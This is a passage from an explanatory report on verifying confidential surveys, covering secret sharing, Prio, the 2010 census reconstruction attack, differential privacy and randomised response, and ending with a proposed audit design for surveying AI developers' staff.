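Even a correct calculation gives a false total if an employer submits a false payroll. If employer 3 enters 345 instead of 245, its pieces look just as random as before, every addition is correct, and the total comes out as 775.

Small lies by a few employers would hardly matter in a study this large. Suppose the 101 employers in the 2025 round were all alike, with women earning 88 cents to the dollar. If one employer overstated its women's pay by 10%, the result would move by less than a tenth of a cent. If all of them overstated it by 5%, the gap would shrink from 12 cents to less than 8. One employer that accidentally typed an extra zero in its women's pay would distort the result more, raising the overall figure from 88 cents to about 96.

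To prevent such errors, the organisers trained employers to use the system, and the web page highlighted suspicious entries. Employers who noticed a mistake could resubmit and overwrite their earlier figures while the collection was open, usually for about two weeks. After that, a mistake was often impossible to fix because nobody could see which employer had made it.

In a related project in 2018, nine companies used a version of the software to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses. The software could only handle figures up to about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger. The team converted all the hidden pieces to a format that could hold larger numbers, without reconstructing any company's figure. It learned only that this company had exceeded the limit, which anyone could have worked out from its public earnings reports.

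These precautions help employers who want to be accurate, but they don't stop an employer who is determined to lie. Lapets and colleagues wrote in 2016 that BWWC has to trust employers to submit valid data. The organisers don't report anyone comparing an employer's entries with its actual payroll. Boston's employers probably have little reason to cheat, since they volunteered and nobody publishes their individual results.

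That may change as the method spreads. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes a state law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit pay data, and the platform the university is building for this. Employers who take part only because the law requires it may be less careful.

### How Prio rejects impossible answers

Payroll totals can be almost any size, but a yes/no answer should be 1 or 0. Simple secret sharing can't enforce that limit. An employee can split 1,000 into random-looking pieces as easily as 1, and no server can detect the difference from the piece it receives.

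In the running example, 78 of 120 staff said yes. If one of the 78 submitted 1,000 instead of 1, the total would be 1,077, which is obviously wrong, but nobody could find the bad answer and remove it. A more careful cheat would submit 21, making the total 98 of 120, or 82%, which would look normal.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, describe a system that rejects such answers without opening them. It relies on the fact that a number multiplied by the number one below it gives zero only for 0 and 1. For 21, the product is 21 × 20 = 420. The servers can easily add numbers they hold in pieces, but multiplying them is harder, so the employee's device does the multiplication and proves that it did so correctly:

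1. The device draws two straight lines, each starting at a random height. One step along, the first line reaches the employee's answer and the second reaches the answer minus one.
2. The device multiplies the heights of the two lines at every point, which produces a curve. If the answer is 0 or 1, the curve's height is zero one step along.
3. The device splits the curve and the two starting heights into pieces, and sends each server one piece of everything. With its piece of the answer, each server can work out its own pieces of the two lines.
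4. The servers choose a random point and check that the curve's height there equals the product of the lines' heights.
5. The servers combine their pieces of the curve's height one step along and check that it is zero.

This example shows an honest yes and an attempt to submit 21, with starting heights of 4 and 7. The servers happen to choose the point five steps along. The sums use ordinary numbers, not clock arithmetic.

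| | Honest yes (1) | Attempt to submit 21 |
|---|---|---|
| First line, one step along | 1 | 21 |
| Second line, one step along | 0 | 20 |
| Submitted curve, one step along | 0 | 0 (should be 420) |
| Product of the lines, five steps along | −11 × −28 = 308 | 89 × 72 = 6,408 |
| Submitted curve, five steps along | 308 | −4,092 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

A cheat who submitted the true curve would fail step 5, because the curve's height one step along is 420 rather than zero. She can change the curve to make that height zero, as in the table, but then the curve no longer matches the lines elsewhere.

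The servers never see the heights in step 4. They multiply the heights while they are still in pieces, using two random numbers and their product, all of which the device also sends in pieces. A cheat could send a wrong product, but this wouldn't help her much, because she has to choose all three numbers before she knows which point the servers will check.

For a single yes/no answer, a false proof can pass at most three points. If the servers had only 101 points to choose from, a cheat would succeed up to 3% of the time. With the 87-bit numbers the researchers used in most of their tests, the chance of success is below one in 10²⁵.

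Prio can handle other questions too. For a rating from 1 to 5, the device sends five numbers and proves that one is a 1 and the rest are 0. A device can also send the square of a number, or the product of two answers, which lets the servers fit a trend line. A surveyor could then estimate whether longer-serving staff are more worried, without seeing anyone's answers or length of service.

Prio can't verify that a valid answer is true. In the researchers' example, a car can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h if the maximum accepted value is 200, but it can still report a wrong speed within that limit.

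### Speed, and what dishonest servers can do

The researchers tested a prototype on a psychological questionnaire with 434 true/false questions. A respondent's device took 26 milliseconds to prepare the answers, and a group of five servers around the world took less than two milliseconds on average to process them. At that speed, the servers could process all 120 responses in the running example in under a quarter of a second.

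In another test, the checks and secret sharing made the servers 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, compared with 267 times slower for conventional zero-knowledge proofs. The difference matters to a company that collects data from millions of phones, but either method would be fast enough for a survey of 400 staff.

Individual answers stay private as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude, but the total is correct only if every server is honest. Suppose a university and a staff association each run one server, and the association adds 10 to its sum before publishing it. The result becomes 88 of 120 (73%), and nobody can tell that it is wrong. A dishonest server can also make the others reject a valid answer.

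The researchers considered guarding against dishonest servers but decided that it would weaken privacy too much. If five servers can still produce a correct total when one of them cheats, the answers are safe against three colluding servers instead of four. With two servers, the same safeguard would let either server read the answers.

An attacker can also learn one respondent's answer by blocking everyone else's, submitting his own in their place, and subtracting those from the total. The servers can prevent this by keeping a list of registered respondents and waiting until enough of them have answered. He could also keep that respondent offline during a second survey and compare the two totals, as in the example of the lawyer. The researchers suggest adding random noise to the published result to protect against that.

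### From prototype to specification

Mozilla has tested Prio in its Firefox browser. Apple and Google used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect statistics from phones that warned people about possible exposure to the virus. In these cases software reported what a device had recorded, so the companies didn't need respondents to feel safe giving an honest opinion.

Engineers from Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and the nonprofit ISRG are writing a public specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026). Patton, Rosulek and Schoppmann (2024) analysed one of its two methods, Prio3, and describe it as based on Prio. A common specification would let a university and a law firm run software from different suppliers and still check the same answers.

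The specification was still a draft in August 2026, when it reached version 22. According to the Barnes and colleagues status page, it belongs to the Internet Research Task Force, which publishes research and doesn't set internet standards. Its intended status is "Informational", so even the final version would not be an official standard. Programmers can still use it, but a survey organiser would be wrong to call Prio an official standard.

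### Splitting one developer's survey between two bodies

A developer's staff could use Prio with the two servers from the earlier secret-sharing example, one at a university and one at a staff association. The employer shouldn't run either server or pay for both, because to see individual answers it would then need to win over only one other organisation, or none.

Prio doesn't check who is entitled to answer. If each employee signs her submission with a registered key, the servers can enforce one answer per person, but the people running them can also see who took part. An anonymous credential like the one in ANONIZE would enforce the same limit without revealing who took part.

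Both bodies also have to keep operating and preserve their data until the count. If either loses its sum, the other's is meaningless. IACR's election had a similar problem after one trustee lost his key.

### Pooling answers from several developers

Developers might accept a survey more readily if nobody could single out their company. Suppose that five developers ask staff the same question and enter their results into a system like Boston's:

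| Developer | Answers | Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| B | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| C | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| D | 80 | 22 | 28% |
| E | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All five | 500 | 250 | 50% |

Only the last row becomes public. Readers learn that half of the respondents want a delay, but not that support is more than twice as high at developer A as at developer D. This protects the companies, but it hides the difference between them, which is probably what a regulator would most like to know.

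The false-input problem is more serious here than in the Boston study. If developer A enters 48 yeses instead of 78, the pooled share falls to 44% and nobody can trace the change. Hiding each company's result gives that company less reason to cheat for its own benefit, but all five may want a reassuring figure for the whole industry, especially if a government is considering new rules.

Having staff send their answers straight to two outside bodies through Prio would be safer, because no employer could alter them. Each body could add up its pieces of the answers from all five companies before publishing anything. The two bodies would still have to cooperate to see any one company's result.

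Five is also a small number of participants. If developer D pulled out of a rerun a week later and the other four got the same results, anyone with both totals could subtract one from the other and learn that 22 of D's 80 people had said yes. AIWI's survey covers six companies, so if two dropped out, it would fall below the minimum of five that Boston's software used in 2016.

### When nobody holds the records

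The critics of LaCour's study found the problems by examining thousands of individual answers. If a surveyor has published only a total computed by secret sharing, there is no file of individual answers to examine. An auditor could phone 47 respondents and ask what they said, but would have no stored answers to compare with theirs. As with Helios, the surveyor can't remove suspicious answers or add an unplanned breakdown afterwards. In Boston, the organisers have to agree on every calculation before employers start entering data.

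The university and BWWC can delay this loss. As long as the university keeps the masked figures and BWWC keeps the key to the masks, they could open a few employers' entries for an auditor. For employer 1, the auditor would get 760 from the university and 640 from BWWC, subtract to find 120 and compare that with the payroll. The mask has to come from BWWC, not the employer, because if the true payroll were 150, the employer could hide its false entry by claiming that the mask had been 610.

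If 10 of the 101 employers in the 2025 round had submitted false figures, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor would not see the other 76 payrolls. The audit is possible only until BWWC destroys its key. The 2016 design expects BWWC to do this after the count if the participants have agreed.

An audit of a staff survey would be weaker, because an opinion, unlike a payroll, leaves no traces in bank records or tax filings. The two bodies could keep their pieces for a month and open a random sample of answers, if respondents had agreed in advance. The auditor could then ask each person in the sample whether the answer was the one she gave. But during that month, anyone who broke into both servers could read all 120 answers. Prio's servers can instead delete each piece as soon as they add it to their running total. That protects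 respondents much better but destroys the evidence that a server added the pieces correctly.

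## The 2010 US census: when correct totals expose individuals

A total can pass every check and still reveal what somebody said, as in the example of the lawyer. The risk grows when a surveyor publishes many tables about the same people. The US Census Bureau tested this on its 2010 census and found that outsiders could reconstruct individuals' records from many of the published totals.

### Rebuilding records from tables

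The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in about 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas in its tables. Some blocks had a single resident. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau swapped some households' data between places and released individual records only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published detailed tables for every block, because statistical agencies commonly assumed that totals were safer than individual records.

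Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Their simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident, whom three tables together describe fully. One table shows that this person is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic.

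For larger blocks, the researchers treated the tables as a system of equations. The unknowns are whole numbers that count the people with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and every published figure is the sum of some of them. For a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents, all the unknowns add up to 16, with those for Black residents adding up to 12, white residents to four and Hispanic residents to zero. Further tables split the residents by sex and age within each race. Software then searches for whole numbers that satisfy every equation, and for this block only one set of 16 records fits. Anyone who knows that the block's only man in his late sixties lives at a certain address can find his race in those records.

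The researchers also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Nationwide, no other solution could differ from theirs in more than about 20% of records. These results use age groups, some of them five years wide, because most block tables don't give exact ages. They also describe the file after swapping. Using age groups, 92% of the rebuilt records matched the original census answers, but only 47% matched when age had to be correct to the exact year.

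A rebuilt record has no name on it. To add names, the researchers used commercial files from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They found a matching record for 166 million people, and confirmed the person, race and ethnicity for 68 million of them (41%). With a list of people as accurate as the census itself, they would have found 268 million matches and been right about 209 million (78%).

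### How many matches are luck?

The Bureau had used earlier versions of these results in court to defend its plan to add random noise to the 2020 census. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, called them "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never checked how many matches guessing would produce. At the time, the Bureau reported that 46.5% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity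 is correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure. They also noted that the Bureau's match rate was higher on large blocks, as expected from chance, whereas reconstruction should work best on small ones.

Abowd and colleagues later compared reconstruction themselves with simply guessing that each person had their block's most common race and ethnicity, and the national totals supported the critics. The guess was right for 76 million people in the commercial files, compared with 68 million for reconstruction.

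But the researchers argue that the national totals are the wrong test. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so a stranger can confidently guess a resident's race. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census, so it doesn't expose her answer. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* likewise treats such guesses as ordinary use of the statistics. A better test is whether the tables reveal something about a person that they wouldn't reveal without her answer.

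The researchers therefore looked at people who differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and lived on a block with only one possible reconstruction. Using the commercial files, reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity for about 95% of the people it matched. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 3%, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right for 21%.

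This reply is convincing, although the group is only about 1% of the people the researchers could match by name. It also partly answers Muralidhar's argument, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. That can't be true of blocks with only one solution. Ruggles has argued that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the rebuilt data were wrong, but an investigator can calculate from public data which blocks have only one solution. All the researchers worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors, so it helps that outsiders can rerun the reconstruction, although they can't check the names without the confidential file.

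Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would bother, since age, sex and race are easy to find elsewhere. A staff survey is different because an employer already has everyone's names and job details and may have no other way to learn their opinions.

### A team of five

Suppose that a team of five rates the statement "The company would act on a safety concern I raised" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The surveyor publishes only a few summary figures:

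| Published so far | Sets of five answers that fit |
|---|---|
| Five people answered | 126 |
| The mean is 2.2 | 8 |
| The median is 1 | 2 |
| One person answered 5 | 1 |

The mean shows that the answers add up to 5 × 2.2 = 11. The median is the middle answer, so if it is 1, the two answers below it must also be 1. The remaining two add up to 11 − 3 = 8, which leaves either 3 and 5 or 4 and 4. The last figure in the table rules out 4 and 4, so the answers are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5.

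The manager doesn't yet know who gave which answer. If another table showed that the answers of the team's two longest-serving members averaged 4, those answers would add up to 8, so the three newer members must have given the 1s. The manager would then know that all three strongly disagree, although every published figure covers at least two people.

### Hiding, merging and leaving out

A minimum cell size of ten would stop the surveyor from publishing any of the figures above for this team. But if the surveyor publishes results for everyone and for every other team, a reader can subtract to recover the missing team's results. So the surveyor has to hide a second team as well, which statisticians call complementary suppression. When the Bureau tried its 1980 suppression rules on the 2010 tables for drawing voting districts, the rules blanked out up to 84% of the cells in a table, even without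 complementary suppression.

Merging teams loses less. If a neighbouring team of eight has a mean of 3.5, the merged team of 13 has a mean of 3.0, and nobody can tell from that figure alone what the five people said. But readers also can't see that most of one team distrusts the company. The protection disappears if the manager of the eight receives a separate report for that team, because subtracting its total of 28 from the merged total of 39 again gives 11 for the other five.

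Publishing fewer tables leaves more possible solutions. Without the median and the count of 5s, eight sets of answers fit the mean of 2.2. In the census experiment, leaving out two of the 34 tables reduced the number of people on blocks with one solution from 97 million to 83 million, which helps but still leaves many people exposed.

All three defences keep the published figures exact, so an auditor can still check the sums. But they require the surveyor to predict what readers already know and what others will publish later.

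### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on such predictions. The surveyor adds random noise to each result, and a formula limits how much the result can depend on one person:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

*M* is the procedure that turns answers into a published figure, *D* and *D′* are two sets of answers that differ in one person's answer, and *S* is any set of possible published figures. The surveyor chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so changing one person's answer can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

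For a count of yes answers, the surveyor can draw the noise *x* from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a density of (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). Take the lawyer from the running example, whose answer determines whether the true count is 78 or 77. At ε = 1, the densities are:

| Published count | If the lawyer said yes (78) | If the lawyer said no (77) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.37 |
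| 77.5 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 1 |
| 79 | 0.184 | 0.068 | 2.7 |

If a colleague thought beforehand that the lawyer was equally likely to say yes or no, the published count can raise the colleague's confidence in either answer to 73% at most. This holds even if the colleague knows how the other 119 people answered.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1, which is 1.2 percentage points among 120 respondents. Even if the surveyor had picked the 120 at random from the 400 staff, sampling would add an error of about 3.6 points, so the noise would hardly matter. Among 16 respondents, the same noise is 8.8 points. If Anthropic had added this noise, a true count of zero would have come out between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time.

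Each further table about the same people weakens their privacy, because the epsilons add up. Two tables at ε = 1 could raise the colleague's estimate to 88%. To publish ten tables with a total ε of 1, the surveyor could give each an ε of 0.1, but the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 14 people, or 12 percentage points among 120. The epsilons don't add up across tables for separate teams, since each person is in only one team. But in a team of five, noise of 1.4 people is 28 points, which would make the result nearly useless.

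The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data and compared it with swapping. These are the results for the most exposed group, the people who differed from their neighbours, using the commercial files:

| Method | Inferences about race and ethnicity that were right |
|---|---|
| Tables as published in 2010 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 98% |
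| Swapping 50% of households | 76% |
| Noise from the 2020 method | 22% |
| No reconstruction, guessing from the block's proportions | 21% |

Light swapping did worse than the published tables, probably because the swapping used in 2010 had concentrated on small blocks. Swapping half of all households made most of the statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did, and it still left the group exposed.

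### Randomised response

Differential privacy as described so far requires respondents to trust the surveyor, who sees their true answers before adding noise. With *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents add the noise themselves.

In one version, each person flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Anyone who says yes can claim that the coin determined their answer. A person who wants a delay says yes 75% of the time, and a person who doesn't says yes 25% of the time. This three-to-one ratio corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

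The surveyor can still estimate the total. About 60 of the 120 respondents answer truthfully, and of the other 60, about 30 say yes by chance. If the surveyor receives 69 yeses, subtracting those 30 leaves 39, and doubling that gives an estimated total of 78.

The coins make this estimate less precise, giving it a standard deviation of about 9.5 people, or 7.9 points. Laplace noise with the same ε would add only 1.1 points, and the coin method would need about 6,500 respondents to match that. With 16 respondents, the coins would add an error of about 22 points.

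False answers also do more damage, because the surveyor doubles whatever remains after the subtraction. Suppose that 20 impostors join the 120 staff and all say yes without flipping. The surveyor receives about 89 yeses from 140 people, subtracts 35 and doubles the remaining 54 to get 108, or 77%. Nervous staff who refuse to say yes even when the coin tells them to cause a similar problem:

| | Direct question | Randomised response, on average |
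|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the instructions | 65% | 65% |
| Twenty impostors say yes | 70% | 77% |
| Twenty staff who want a delay always say no | 48% | 40% |

Randomised response should make staff less nervous, so fewer may give false answers. But they have to understand and trust a procedure that sounds odd.

### Noise as an excuse

Adding noise to a figure makes it harder to audit. If the surveyor counts 78 yeses and publishes 75, the difference could be noise or a lie. The surveyor can't reveal the noise to show which it was, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact count.

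A careful cheat could draw the noise ten times and publish the lowest result. At ε = 1, this would typically lower the count by two, and an auditor who saw the records would find nothing unusual about noise of that size. At ε = 0.1, it would typically lower the count by 20, turning 65% into 48%.

Adding noise can also make the public distrust honest publishers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use" of noise had cast doubt on the integrity of the department's products, but didn't respond when asked for examples. The Bureau can now only publish less detailed figures or withhold them. One expert told MTPR that some counties with a few hundred residents might lose their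 data altogether. Officials later conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

An auditor whom everyone trusts could draw the noise in private and confirm that the surveyor used it. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe a way to prove that the noise is fair without anyone but the surveyor knowing what it is. The noise is a number of coin flips, which the surveyor and a verifier produce together:

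1. Each respondent's device publishes a commitment to the answer and sends the answer to the surveyor.
2. The surveyor picks a series of private coins, each 0 or 1, publishes a commitment to each and proves that it contains nothing else.
3. The surveyor and the verifier create an equal number of public coins. For each one, both commit to a random number before either reveals it, and the sum of the two numbers decides the coin. Neither side can steer the result.
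4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the surveyor turns the private coin over.
5. The surveyor adds the resulting coins to the count of yes answers and publishes the sum.

With four coins, this might look as follows:

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Public coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting coins add up to 1, so the surveyor publishes 78 + 1 = 79. Readers subtract 2, the average for four fair coins, and get 77. The surveyor couldn't choose the noise because the private coins were fixed before the public ones existed, and the verifier can't work it out because the private coins stay secret. Anyone can combine the commitments without opening them, much as with the ballots in Helios, and check that the result matches the published sum.

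### What the proof costs

Biswas and Cormode give a formula for how many coins are enough. It uses a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the definition. With ε = 1 and δ of about 0.001, the formula gives 763 coins, whose noise would have a standard deviation of 14 people. But adding up the coin probabilities directly shows that just 40 coins are enough. Their noise would have a standard deviation of 3.2 people, or 2.6 points among 120 respondents, which is still more than twice that of the Laplace noise.

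Computing time matters less. In a test with a million respondents and 262,144 coins, creating and checking everything took about 19 seconds, excluding the time to send messages. With 40 coins, processing the coins would take a few thousandths of a second. Using 262,144 coins would be useless for a staff survey because they produce noise with a standard deviation of 256 people.

The method also works when two servers each hold a piece of each answer, as in Prio. Each server has to add its own coins in case the other secretly adds none, so 40 coins each would raise the noise to 4.5 people. Unlike in Prio, a dishonest server can't alter the total or reject a valid answer without being detected. Checking that each answer is valid takes roughly ten times as long as in Prio.

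A surveyor can still stop after seeing the noise and blame a computer fault. Everyone would notice, but the surveyor might get to draw the noise again, so the rules should specify in advance what happens after a failed run. The proof also doesn't show that the respondents are staff. The method assumes limits on computing power, because Biswas and Cormode prove that no such scheme is secure against both a surveyor and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

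Researchers have since extended the idea to medians, which Anthropic used for its staff's productivity estimates (*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, 2025), and to systems with several servers and a separate verifier (*VDDP*, 2025). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that these proofs are still hard to build because the usual ways of generating noise don't translate easily into the arithmetic that zero-knowledge proofs require.

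Small surveys remain the hardest case. *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that the noise needed to protect a small dataset can make it hard or impossible to use. The paper develops proofs for a related method, PAC Privacy, which aims to add only as much noise as protection requires. With 16 respondents, even the 40-coin version would add an error of about 20 percentage points, so readers could hardly tell Anthropic's original five yeses from none.

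## Comparing the cases, and a design for a survey of AI developers' staff

None of the cases covers all five checks. In the table, "yes" means someone other than the surveyor can do the check if the people in the trust column are honest. "Partly" means the check works only for some records or only if respondents help.

| Case | Eligibility | Uniqueness | Integrity | Completeness | Tabulation | Whom one has to trust | What it exposes |
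|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey of 16 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Anthropic | Every answer, to the employer |
| AIWI's survey | No | No | No | No | No | AIWI | Contact details, if respondents leave them |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | The organisers, for 267 entries | 867 names |
| LaCour's data file | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | The author | Answers without names |
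| cascad | No | No | No | No | Yes | cascad and whoever collected the data | Records, to the reviewer |
| ANONIZE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | The registrar and whoever writes the roster | Answers without names |
| Helios | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | The trustees and whoever runs the login | Who took part |
| Boston wage-gap study | No | No | No | No | No | The university, BWWC and the employers | Only totals |
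| 2010 census | No | No | No | No | Partly | The Census Bureau | Individual records, through the totals |

Completeness is the only check with no "yes" for any of the cases. In some cases outsiders can check it, but only if signers or respondents notice that something is missing. Checking eligibility depends on someone writing a list of eligible people, and AIWI has no such list.

The cases differ most in what happens to the records. LaCour's critics needed a file of answers, and cascad needs one to rerun an analysis. The Boston study leaves no readable file, which is why it gets a no on all five checks and exposes little. Helios keeps every record but leaves it encrypted, and a staff survey could do the same. In the census, the exposure came from the published tables, which none of the five checks covers.

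### A design for 400 staff

Suppose a university wants to ask the developer's 400 staff whether the company should delay its next model. It shares the work with a law firm, which registers participants, and an auditor, who opens the answers. None of the three reports to the developer.

| Step | What happens | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The university publishes the question, the rules for excluding answers and the planned analysis | Changing the rules after seeing the answers | A slanted question |
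| 2. Roster | The employer and a staff association each supply a list, and the auditor settles the differences | The employer leaves out critics or adds friends | Both lists omit the same contractors |
| 3. Credential | The law firm registers all 400 people, whether or not they plan to answer | Outsiders answer, or staff answer twice | The law firm issues extra credentials |
| 4. Submission | A personal phone encrypts the answer for the auditor and sends it with a one-time tag and a commitment | The university reads the answers | A manager watches the screen, or the app is faulty |
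| 5. Commitment | The university publishes all tags and commitments in random order before anyone opens an answer | Someone changes an answer later | Missing answers that no respondent looks for |
| 6. Tally | The auditor opens the answers, checks them against the commitments and passes them to the university for a second count | A wrong total | The auditor and the university lie together |
| 7. Audit | The auditor speaks with a random sample of people on the roster | Invented staff | Staff who lend or sell credentials |
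| 8. Release | The university publishes the result on a fixed date, with only the breakdowns in the plan | Buried results and identification by subtraction | Groups in which nearly everyone agrees |

Encryption makes deleting answers much less useful. The university can't read the 120 answers it holds, so it can't pick out the noes. Deleting answers at random wouldn't let the university choose which way the result moves.

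The respondent's own phone makes the commitment, so the university can't alter her answer before publishing the list. The phone can also check automatically that its commitment is on the list. If half of the respondents' phones do so and the university has dropped five answers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five people finds out, compared with 41% in the Helios example, where one person in ten checked by hand. An employee whose commitment is missing can send the auditor her tag and a receipt that the university signed when it accepted her answer, without giving her name.

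After checking the list, the phone deletes the random numbers it used to seal the answer. A manager who later forces Ana to hand over her secret can work out her tag and see that she took part, but can't recover her answer.

The law firm could keep a spare copy of the decryption key in case the auditor loses the original, as one of IACR's trustees lost a key. A second copy makes a leak of the key more likely, but a leak would do less harm than in Helios because the survey answers have no names beside them.

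If 20 of the 400 names are invented, a random sample of 55 is enough to give the auditor a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The auditor checks the 55 names against payroll records and asks each person whether they work for the developer, registered for the survey and answered it, but never what they said.

These conversations are a much worse way to catch a dishonest law firm. The firm could issue extra credentials in the names of real staff and use them to send in 30 answers, making 150 in total. If all 150 were genuine, about 21 of the 55 people would say that they answered. Only 16 or 17 would say so, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Requiring signatures from two separate firms on every credential would help, though all 400 people would have to register twice.

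The university publishes exact figures in step 8 because added noise would make the count harder to audit. Because the figures are exact, it has to refuse later requests for extra tables, including one that leaves out the legal team.

### When only 16 people answer

Most of this would be wasted on a survey like Anthropic's. Credentials do little to hide the answers of 16 people whom the company chose, and nothing if all of them give the same answer. An auditor can speak with everyone, since 16 calls of 20 minutes take less than five and a half hours.

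A cheaper version could work like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor a list of everyone eligible, and the auditor draws 16 people at random.
2. The auditor publishes the question in advance, asks for a percentage instead of a yes or no, and says what result would count against the model.
3. Respondents send their answers to the auditor from a personal address. The employer never receives them.
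4. The auditor calls all 16 people to ask what they meant, including those with reassuring answers.
5. The auditor publishes the results before and after the calls, and destroys the names on an announced date.

With these steps, the auditor would have found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey without relying on the company to mention it. The fourth step would also have caught misunderstandings among the 11 people who first said "unlikely". A unanimous result would reveal everyone's answer, so the auditor could decide beforehand to report any count from zero to three as "fewer than four", though readers would lose some detail.

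The auditor should also judge whether the developer's public summary leaves out too much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence, including detailed survey results.

Respondents have to trust the auditor with their names, and finding no one in so small a sample who gives a particular answer still can't rule out a sizeable minority of staff who would. For a question that people would be afraid to answer under their own names, surveying all 400 staff with the full design would be better.

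### Is the full design worth the trouble?

One view is that a reputable surveyor, a published method and an outside auditor are enough. A university has a reputation to lose, and staff understand a promise of confidentiality better than a zero-knowledge proof. An unfamiliar app might discourage some from responding. If it cut respondents from 120 to 80 and 65% still said yes, support among all 400 staff could be anywhere from 13% to 93%, compared with 19.5% to 89.5% before. The 65% could also change. If 30 of the 40 who dropped out wanted a delay, the survey would show 48 of 80 in favour, or 60%.

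The opposing view is that the stakes are too high, and the employer too interested in the result, to rely on anyone's promise of confidentiality. Even an honest university might fail to protect a file of names, and staff may no longer believe such promises. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. The fear also counts somewhat against the full design, because the survey app is on a personal phone. Registering all 400 people helps, because nobody can then infer a person's opinions from the fact that they have the app.

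In a 1995 review of experiments, Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that assurances of confidentiality slightly improved response when the questions were sensitive. In an earlier experiment, Singer and others found that elaborate assurances could backfire, apparently because they led people to expect more threatening questions. This research is decades old and didn't involve staff who could lose valuable equity. It also tested the effect of what surveyors told people, whereas the full design changes what a surveyor can find out.

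The university could run its own experiment by giving half of the staff a short description of the system and the other half a long one. With 200 people in each group and a response rate of around 30%, the experiment would reliably detect a difference in response rates only if it were about 13 percentage points or more.

Much of the disagreement concerns the credential, because staff would notice it most, since they have to register and install an app. Publishing the plan, comparing two rosters and auditing a sample require little or no effort from most respondents, so any large survey could include them. Credentials seem worth adding when the employer has a strong reason to want the names, or when the result could influence a law or the release of a model. Otherwise, a confidential survey with personal links is simpler.

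### Who could run it

A university could plausibly run the survey, and Coventry has already helped AIWI develop its own. The staff association could be harder to find. The Irish Times describes a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. It might be able to supply the second roster, but it shouldn't count the answers because it has a stake in the result.

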